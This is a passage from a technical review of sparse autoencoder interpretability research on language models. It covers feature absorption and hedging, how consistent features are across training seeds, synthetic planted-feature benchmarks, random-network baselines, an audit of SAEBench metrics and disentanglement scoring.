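The earlier example, in which 30% of inputs are dogs of other breeds and 10% are labradors, shows why this helps. If the inner group contains only the dog latent and that latent does not fire on labradors, the inner group's squared error on labradors rises from 1 to 2, which adds 0.10 to the average loss. Full absorption reduces the outer group's L1 penalty by only about $0.06\lambda$, so it now increases the total loss unless the penalty is very strong.

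The drawback of nesting is that it increases hedging, as Chanin and colleagues show in their hedging study. An inner group is a narrow SAE, so training pushes it, like the SAE with one latent, to mix the labrador feature into the dog atom. In the example, mixing lowered the one-latent SAE's error by 30%.

One proposal is to give each group's loss its own weight so that absorption and hedging partly cancel, since absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it. In a simulation with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features. A weight of 0 gave ordinary absorption, and a very high weight gave hedging.

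They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with inner groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents and ten random seeds for each setting. Weighting each group 0.75 times as much as the next larger one kept absorption low and worked better than either an ordinary SAE or the standard Matryoshka design on several measures, including concept detection with a few latents. But higher inner weights did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain why this result differed from that of a similar test.

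Matryoshka SAEs are an improvement where missed cases matter most, but the true dictionary still isn't the optimum of their training objective. The right weight depends on how often each child feature occurs with its parent, and Chanin and colleagues show that one weight can't always suit every feature. The group sizes also impose a ranking from general to specific, and nobody knows where the language model's features belong in it.

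Other designs build in different kinds of dependence. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that the usual loss treats neighbouring parts of an image as unrelated, so one object can be split among several latents. Its Spatial-SAE encourages neighbouring parts to share latents. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the synthetic data had the spatial structure that the method assumes. On a real image model, it reconstructed fine detail less well. An equivalent for text would need a similarly good assumption about which features persist from one token to the next.

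## Training the same autoencoder twice

Every training run should produce similar errors of absorption and hedging, because these errors lower the loss. Other errors depend on chance. We can look for them by training the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. This is the simplest test of identifiability on a real language model.

### Less than half the latents in common

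In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

The latents of the two autoencoders were matched one to one twice, once by atom and once by encoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. Most latents had either a close counterpart or a nearly unrelated one. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%.

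On Pythia, the overlap between runs fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them could be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, both had more overlap than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both runs.

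Paulo and Belrose call the unshared latents orphans. Orphans were often the least active latents, though some were active more often than latents found in every run. To see whether orphans meant anything, Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many orphans also had good descriptions. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned counterpart, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

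Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of the model's features.

### Higher agreement under other settings

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained seven SAE designs on the residual streams of Pythia-160M (16,384 latents) and Gemma-2-2B (65,536 latents). For each design, they tried several sparsity settings and kept the setting whose runs agreed most. They call their score a mean correlation coefficient, but it compares atoms, so it is DCS with signs ignored. The table shows six of the seven designs. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of fixing the number for each input.

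| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report such scores routinely. If atoms recur, researchers can reuse labels from one run in the next, and others can try to replicate findings about particular latents. Agreement would also give some reason to trust descriptions of an SAE trained on private data. They also want the scores broken down by how often latents are active, because an average hides large differences. In the TopK SAE on Pythia, the mean similarity was 0.51 for the 127 rarest latents and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent.

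They also offer a theoretical reason for TopK's lead, based on a theorem about the uniqueness of sparse dictionaries. But for their Pythia SAE, the theorem requires exact reconstruction of about $10^{133}$ specially chosen activations, so the lead is better treated as an experimental result.

### How both results can be right

One study reports the mean similarity between matched atoms, and the other reports the share that pass a threshold. If two-thirds of atoms have a similarity of 0.95 with their counterparts and the rest have 0.5, the mean is 0.80, but a third of the atoms fail a threshold of 0.7. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE on Pythia, 17% of matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58. At most 83% of its latents could therefore pass Paulo and Belrose's test, and the test's requirement on encoder directions might exclude more.

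The settings also differed. Song and colleagues' Pythia SAE had half as many latents, and its most consistent version used $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose had found that fewer latents and a smaller $k$ both increase overlap. Training length can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none.

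The disagreement about architecture is harder to resolve. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse on both models. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE on Pythia had many latents that were rarely active, which lowered its score. It also scored best at the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. Choi and colleagues found that ReLU codes agreed better than TopK codes on Pythia, so the ranking probably depends on the training recipe as much as on the activation function.

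Agreement between SAEs also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference with 5 million training tokens, and 29% did with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so the atoms can still be changing after the loss has levelled off. These runs differed in their data, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from tests that change only the seed.

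Even runs with well-matched dictionaries can activate different latents on the same text, as Nelson and colleagues found for TopK SAEs on Pythia.

### Tying the atoms to the data

One way to make runs agree is to restrict where atoms can lie. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a DCS of only about 0.5 between TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model. They took this to mean, to a first approximation, that half the concepts survived and half were replaced. But because DCS is a mean cosine similarity, it could also be 0.5 if every atom turned by 60 degrees.

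Their archetypal SAE builds each atom as a weighted average of activations:

$$w_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ji}\, x_i, \qquad c_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{ji} = 1$$

Training adjusts the weights $c_{ji}$ rather than the atoms directly, so the atoms stay inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region containing all the activations. In an ordinary SAE, an atom can point in a direction that isn't close to any activation, and such directions can differ between runs. The constraint rules out many of these directions. It works with any encoder, including TopK and JumpReLU.

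Fel and colleagues report that this makes SAEs about as stable as classical dictionary-learning methods, which were more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed less well. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the hull, and its reconstructions match those of standard SAEs. They also report more structured dictionaries on two benchmarks. One tests whether atoms recover known classification directions, and the other tests whether they separate artificial mixtures of images. This evidence all comes from image models.

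Under the constraint, a full set of weights would contain one number for every pair of atom and activation. With 16,384 atoms and 250 million activations, that is about four trillion numbers, so in practice the averages have to use far fewer points.

More seriously, the true directions may lie outside the region. In the earlier example, the activations were $f_1$ for other dogs and $f_1 + f_2$ for labradors. Any weighted average of these contains at least as much of $f_1$ as of $f_2$, so no atom can point along $f_2$ alone. The closest possible atom is the absorbed one, $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, which is 45 degrees away from $f_2$. The strict constraint would therefore make the runs agree by excluding the correct dictionary.

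### What disagreement rules out

Two different dictionaries can't both be the one true set of features, so Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as necessary for recovering that set. When the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are true features, a clear disagreement means that at least one run has missed some of them.

This no longer follows when an SAE has spare latents. In one simulation, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The recovery score for the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The recovery score used only the best one-to-one matches for the 80 true features, whereas the agreement score averaged over all 160 latents. Both runs could contain almost every true feature and differ mainly in how they used the spare latents, but on a real model nobody would know which latents were spare.

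When the SAE had only 80 latents for 800 true features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Even the 0.75 may overstate how well the SAE did. The team's listed settings for a simulation of this size used 20-dimensional activations, where the closest of 800 random directions to any given atom typically has a similarity of about 0.67.

### A wrong atom that every run finds

Suppose a language model has perpendicular features $f_1$ for Icelandic and $f_2$ for poetry, but the only Icelandic documents in the SAE's training text are also its only poems. The two features are then always active together. If they also always have the same strength $a$, every activation where they are active is $a(f_1+f_2)$. With the true atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$, the code has two active latents and an L1 norm of $2a$, while with the single atom $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ it has one active latent and an L1 norm of about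 $1.41a$.

Every successful run will learn the single atom, so the runs will agree perfectly. The atom has a similarity of 0.71 with each true direction, just enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match with either. Its latent would still be active on an English poem, and a researcher might conclude that the model had detected Icelandic. More training on the same text wouldn't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that reconstruction can't reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

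Absorbed atoms can be stable for a similar reason, since the loss keeps falling as the atom moves towards the wrong direction.

Runs can also agree because of the procedure. PCA gives the same directions every time if the variances differ, even when it returns the sum and difference of two correlated concepts instead of the concepts themselves. Shared starting weights can also produce agreement, and they are easier to overlook. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched latents between SAEs on adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed.

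Song and colleagues warn against choosing settings for high agreement alone, because runs that agree but reconstruct poorly may be consistently missing the same features. In their simulations, setting $k$ below the true number of active features damaged recovery more than setting it above. On Pythia, however, agreement was highest at the smallest $k$ they tried. That value could be right, or the runs might agree just on the features that are easiest to find.

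Agreement did track recovery in the simulations by Choi and colleagues, but the simulated features occurred independently. The simulations therefore didn't include correlated pairs, like Icelandic and poetry, that can lead SAEs to learn the wrong features.

### Are different runs finding different parts of a longer list?

Most latents could still be true features even though the runs disagree. The model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, in which case each run would find only some of them. The orphans with good descriptions support this view, and Paulo and Belrose think a single run probably misses many interpretable features.

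The simplest version of this defence doesn't fit Paulo and Belrose's data. If every feature on the list were equally easy to find, an overlap of 42% between two runs would imply a list of about 78,000 features. The chance that a feature found in one run is absent from eight others would be $0.58^8$, or about 1%. But Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. For the defence to hold, some features would have to be easy to find and many others very hard.

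If the list of features is finite and each has some chance of being found, the share of latents that appear in only one run should approach zero as researchers add runs. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their results significantly better than one falling to zero, but nine runs are too few to show whether the share stops falling or keeps falling very slowly.

If each SAE learns part of a longer list of features, separate runs should overlap more as the dictionary widens toward the size of that list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. The defender could reply that wider SAEs reach rarer features, which training learns less reliably. A more direct test would check whether the orphans from several narrow SAEs all appear in one much wider SAE, as atoms active on the same inputs. If they did, a longer list would be much more plausible. If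 the wide SAE replaced them with more new atoms, the orphans would look more like products of particular runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest instead that different runs may learn different axes for the same information. In their SAEs, individual unstable atoms rarely reappeared across runs, but together they occupied a similar lower-dimensional subspace each time. The same effect appeared in their simulation, where SAEs recovered the subspace of the true features but not the individual directions.

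Pooling atoms from several runs may not reveal more about the data. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, no axis is special, and each run might place three atoms 120 degrees apart but at a different starting angle. Pooling the runs would keep adding atoms without revealing anything new about the circle. If we discarded any atom with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, the pool would stop growing at no more than seven atoms. The list would seem complete, but only because there was no room for another sufficiently different direction.

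SAE stitching, which Leask and colleagues used on SAEs of different sizes, could help distinguish these explanations. If adding an orphan to the other run's SAE hardly reduced the error on the inputs where the orphan is active, that SAE probably already represented the same information along other axes.

In a related test, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from a single SAE. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. The removal results make it less likely that each run misses many important features, but a latent with little effect on average could still matter a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

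They also pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones and remained competitive on SAEBench. Further training moved some atoms back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help reconstruction.

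## Planted features and random baselines

Agreement between runs can't show that the atoms are right. Researchers can test this directly by choosing the true features themselves, generating activations from them and checking whether an SAE finds them. They can't do this for a trained language model, because its true features are unknown, but they can build an SAE for it with some parts set at random, so that those parts can't be right. If the usual tests score that SAE almost as highly as a properly trained one, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

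### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The artificial activations have 100 dimensions and contain 3,200 true features with random directions. The features activate independently, about 20 at a time, with strengths around 1. In one version, every feature is active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies range from about 0.0003% to 6%, which resembles the long tails seen in real SAEs. The team trained four SAE designs and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

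When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. When the frequencies were long-tailed, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%.

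The long-tailed result looks less extreme if we weight features by how often they occur, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most frequent ones. In this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore missed features that hardly affect the loss, though some of them could still matter to an auditor.

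The obvious objection is that features overlap too much in this setting. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because real SAEs often have about that many latents per dimension, but the same ratio produces much more overlap when there are fewer dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36. For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2B, it is about 0.09.

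We can also estimate how many inactive features would look active. If 20 features of strength 1 are active in 100 dimensions, projecting the activation onto an inactive feature's direction gives random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Around 40 inactive features would then score above 1, the average score of an active feature. With 160 active features in the larger space, only about five inactive features would score above 1.

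Compression can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK found nearly every feature in the same data when frequencies were equal. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed number of active latents, which limits the alternative descriptions that training can find. They didn't test this explanation, and it is slightly surprising because the true number of active features varies between inputs, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to that variation.

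### A benchmark with families of features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Two-thirds of the features are arranged as parents and children in 128 trees, where siblings are never active together. Features are also weakly correlated. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features.

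None of the five SAE designs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs learned the directions closest to the true ones and were best at detecting when features were active, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly. MP-SAEs, which choose atoms one at a time, explained the most variance, but their atoms matched the true directions poorly and they detected features badly.

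When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the MP-SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, whereas the other SAEs explained less variance. A flexible encoder has more ways to fit an activation with the wrong atoms when directions overlap more. This may also be relevant to the multistep encoder that Nelson and colleagues tested on real activations, which had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs.

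Logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. A single linear readout can therefore detect most of these features, so the one-step form of the encoder isn't the main limit in this data. The SAEs had no labels and mostly learned to detect something slightly different from these features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and training, since the activations are sums of feature directions. This conclusion is right for their data, but better optimisation alone might not help, because an SAE with too few latents reduces its error by hedging, and hierarchies among features encourage absorption. They accept that the narrow width encourages mixing, and regard recovering the features under these conditions as the problem that new designs should solve.

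Tests with planted features haven't yet shown which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, measuring the mean cosine similarity between true features and their closest atoms. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka was also last with 100 active latents, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best. The two teams used different training recipes and metrics. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, TopK failed before ReLU as the number of features grew.

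### Grading labels with a language model

On a real model, researchers often judge an SAE by how well its latents can be labelled. Automated interpretability scoring uses one language model to write a label for a latent from text that activates it, and a second to predict from the label where else the latent will be active. In the original version (Bills and colleagues, 2023), the second model predicted the strength of each activation, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Paulo and colleagues (2024) introduced classification tasks that need less compute. In "detection", the model picks out the texts that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the latent.

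Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection. For each of 200 latents, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 strongly activating texts. It then classified 50 other texts that activated the latent and 50 random ones that didn't. The score is the share it classified correctly.

A label can score almost perfectly on this test and still be far too broad, because the test uses equal numbers of texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. Suppose a latent is active on 0.1% of texts, and its label fits all of those and 1% of the others. The label's expected score is 99.5%, but in ordinary text only about one in eleven of the texts it fits would activate the latent.

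### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder.* The atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each atom can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

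The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens. The table averages results over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Probing uses only the most informative latents, and chance is 0.5. Causal editing uses RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
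|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder scored much lower, but about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7. Some latents in the restricted SAEs had quite abstract labels, such as words for kindness and positive traits.

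Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs depends on choosing the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder came closest on probing with one latent and the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing, but neither was close on every test. The soft-frozen SAE also left about 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal.

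Causal editing could hardly have distinguished the trained SAE from the restricted ones at layer 19 of Gemma, because the trained SAE scored only 0.51. The restricted ones scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

The results show that these scores should be compared with a baseline well above chance. Among 73,728 latents, some will be related to a concept such as "French" even if the encoder is random. A random encoder gets a probing accuracy of 0.64, so a score of 0.72 is weaker evidence of a learned feature than a comparison with chance would suggest.

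### How random is a soft-frozen atom?

An atom can turn by 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its original direction. That is a large turn in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The closest of 73,728 random atoms to any given feature direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. If that atom turns the full 37 degrees towards the feature, the similarity rises to about 0.67, just below the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for shared latents.

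Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen atom can reach a given direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out exact recovery, but an atom can be useful for reconstruction or editing without pointing exactly along a feature. The soft-frozen SAE is better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one.

They also tried tighter limits, which partly answers this objection. The last row below shows the frozen decoder with uniformly random atoms, the same kind of atoms the soft-frozen versions start from.

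| Minimum similarity to start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

When a soft-frozen SAE requires each atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its initial direction, the atom can turn by only 18 degrees and reach a similarity of about 0.40 with a given feature. Its causal editing score is still within 0.04 of the trained SAE's. Most of the improvement over fully frozen atoms comes from this rotation, so small movements seem to account for much of the benefit of training. The success of soft-frozen SAEs therefore isn't evidence that random atoms would be enough.

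Training the atoms doesn't improve probing scores. This makes sense because a probe uses only the latents' values, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. A good probing score for an SAE with random atoms shows that its latents carry information about concepts, and that we can't infer anything about an SAE's atoms from a good probing score.

### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

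Another baseline is to train the SAE normally on a randomised language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with itself before training, and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

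On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at most layers, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores for the trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other than to the control's. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as models grew.

A random transformer still gives the same word similar vectors each time it appears, so a latent can respond to "the" or "Tuesday" and get an accurate label. A random linear layer also preserves any sparse structure in its input, because a linear map changes the directions in a sparse sum but not their coefficients. In simulations with artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with a nonlinearity could even make its input look sparser. They leave open which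 effect explains the results on transformers.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random models differed in how widely their strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The standard scores did not reflect this difference because a label such as "the word Tuesday" is at least as easy to verify as a more abstract one.

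Token identity determines much of what a random transformer computes, so a latent for a single word may correctly describe the transformer's activations rather than being something the SAE invented. The problem is that researchers usually take a high score as evidence of something the model learned. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and Heap and colleagues later gave it a title that criticizes the scores. They say explicitly that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

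Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their automated interpretability scores. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because meaningful words are already sparse in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be sparse in the moves.

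### Auditing SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues (2025) gathered the usual tests into SAEBench, which has become the standard way to compare SAE designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures. Besides probing (in two versions), automated interpretability and RAVEL, they include two that switch latents off:

- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)* starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
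- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)* switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and checks that this classifier suffers more than those for other professions.

Chanin tested whether better SAEs get better scores by training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with five designs at seven sparsity levels. He adapted the tests to use planted features as concepts. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's scores and the DCS between learned and true atoms. Probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other tests used $N$ = 10, 100 or 500.

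| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing ranked the SAEs fairly well, but with 16 latents on single features it could not separate good SAEs, because nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their DCS ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP was uninformative at the usual setting of $N = 10$, and it tracked quality better for features the SAEs weren't expected to contain than for features they were expected to contain. SCR worked moderately well at $N = 10$, but with larger $N$ it gave worse SAEs higher scores.

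Chanin also built an oracle SAE whose atoms are 4,096 true directions and whose latents are their exact strengths. At $N = 10$, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Selecting SAEs by SCR can therefore lead researchers to choose a flawed SAE over the correct one.

Degraded SAEs reveal a different set of weaknesses. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and made one version with its atoms shuffled among the latents, and another with random weights and the same average number of active latents. The scores, on a reduced version of the benchmark, were:

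| SAE | Probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | TPP | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled atoms | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling gives almost every latent the wrong atom, but neither probing nor automated interpretability detected the error. The random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is close to the 0.731 that Korznikov and colleagues found for their frozen encoder on the same layer. The two studies therefore give similar estimates of how much accuracy comes from having many random latents to choose from.

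RAVEL easily detected both degraded SAEs, but the frozen decoder, whose atoms are also random, scored 0.55. Unlike the degraded SAEs, the frozen SAE had an encoder that was trained to work with its random atoms. RAVEL can therefore detect a mismatch between decoder and encoder, but not whether the atoms are true features. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability against planted features, because both need concepts expressed in words.

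Some published comparisons look weaker after this audit. Chanin estimates that two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 0.012 on five-latent probing, and by about 0.031 on spurious correlation removal (SCR) at $N = 10$, for the difference to be reliable. The four designs that Nelson and colleagues tested on Pythia differed by only 0.003 in concept detection, and TopK beat iSAE by 0.033 at removing spurious correlations. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why two such tests favoured different Matryoshka weights, but noise or a faulty test is now a plausible explanation.

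SCR and TPP scores at $N = 500$ also fell as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin recommends against using either test. He found that the most reliable test was probing with 113 data sets instead of five, but even that did not separate similar SAEs well. In a comparison of four Matryoshka variants, the top-scoring variant on several tests was different for each of three training seeds.

### What planted features can establish

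Experiments with planted features provide the strongest evidence when they refute a general claim. For example, if SAEs reconstruct even one artificial data set well but learn the wrong atoms, then good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery of the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test, reasoning that a design that fails when activations really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This follows only if the language model is at least as hard as the benchmark in every respect that matters. They set the overlap between features to match a model the size of Gemma-2-2B with about a billion features, but acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for the overlap, correlations or hierarchy. If the real model has far fewer features, a design could fail the benchmark and still work on the model.

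Success with planted features doesn't necessarily carry over to language models either. TopK recovered nearly all the planted features in the simplest setting, but on Gemma its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simple data. They may be right, but they also argue that these tests can't certify whether an SAE has found the right features. If so, the similar scores on Gemma can't show that the trained SAE failed to find them.

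The results of the SAEBench audit also depend on the planted data. Across three variants of SynthSAEBench with different feature frequencies or strengths, SCR's correlation with recovery among the trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These values are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs, but a test validated on one artificial data set may not be valid on another, let alone on a language model.

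Researchers can connect planted features to real activations by comparing how SAEs behave on both. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs score well on probing despite poor reconstruction, and SAEs with more active latents detect more cases of a feature but also produce more false positives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose generating data under rival hypotheses, such as features that lie on curved surfaces, and checking which data make SAEs train as they do on a language model. A clear mismatch would be stronger evidence against a hypothesis than a match would be for it, since quite different generating processes could produce the same training curves.

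## Testing with labelled concepts and interventions

When researchers plant features in artificial activations, they know exactly which features an SAE should find. Labelled text gives them a partial check on real activations. If they generate sentences from a grammar, they know every sentence's tense and sentiment, and can check whether an SAE trained on a real language model has latents for them. They can then change one of those latents and see whether only its concept changes in the output. The labels cover just a few concepts, so even a perfect result would leave most of the SAE's dictionary untested.

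### Scoring a code against labels

For the first kind of check, SAE researchers have borrowed measures from disentanglement research. Eastwood and colleagues published one set, DCI-ES, in 2023. It measures disentanglement, completeness, informativeness, explicitness and size, though size matters less here.

The first two come from a table of importances. Train a classifier to predict each concept from the code, and let $M_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting concept $j$. Suppose there are 11 latents and two concepts:

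| Latent | Tense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each of latents 1 to 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Latent 11 | 0 | 1 |

*Disentanglement* asks whether each latent matters for only one concept. Divide each row by its sum to get shares $p_{ij}$. With $d$ concepts, latent $i$ scores

$$D_i = 1 + \frac{1}{\log d}\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

which is 1 if one concept has the whole share and 0 if all concepts have equal shares. Every latent in the table scores 1.

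*Completeness* measures the extent to which each concept depends on only one latent. It applies the same formula to the columns, with $\log d$ replaced by $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of latents. Sentiment scores 1, but tense scores $1 - \log 10/\log 11$, or 0.04, because it depends equally on ten latents.

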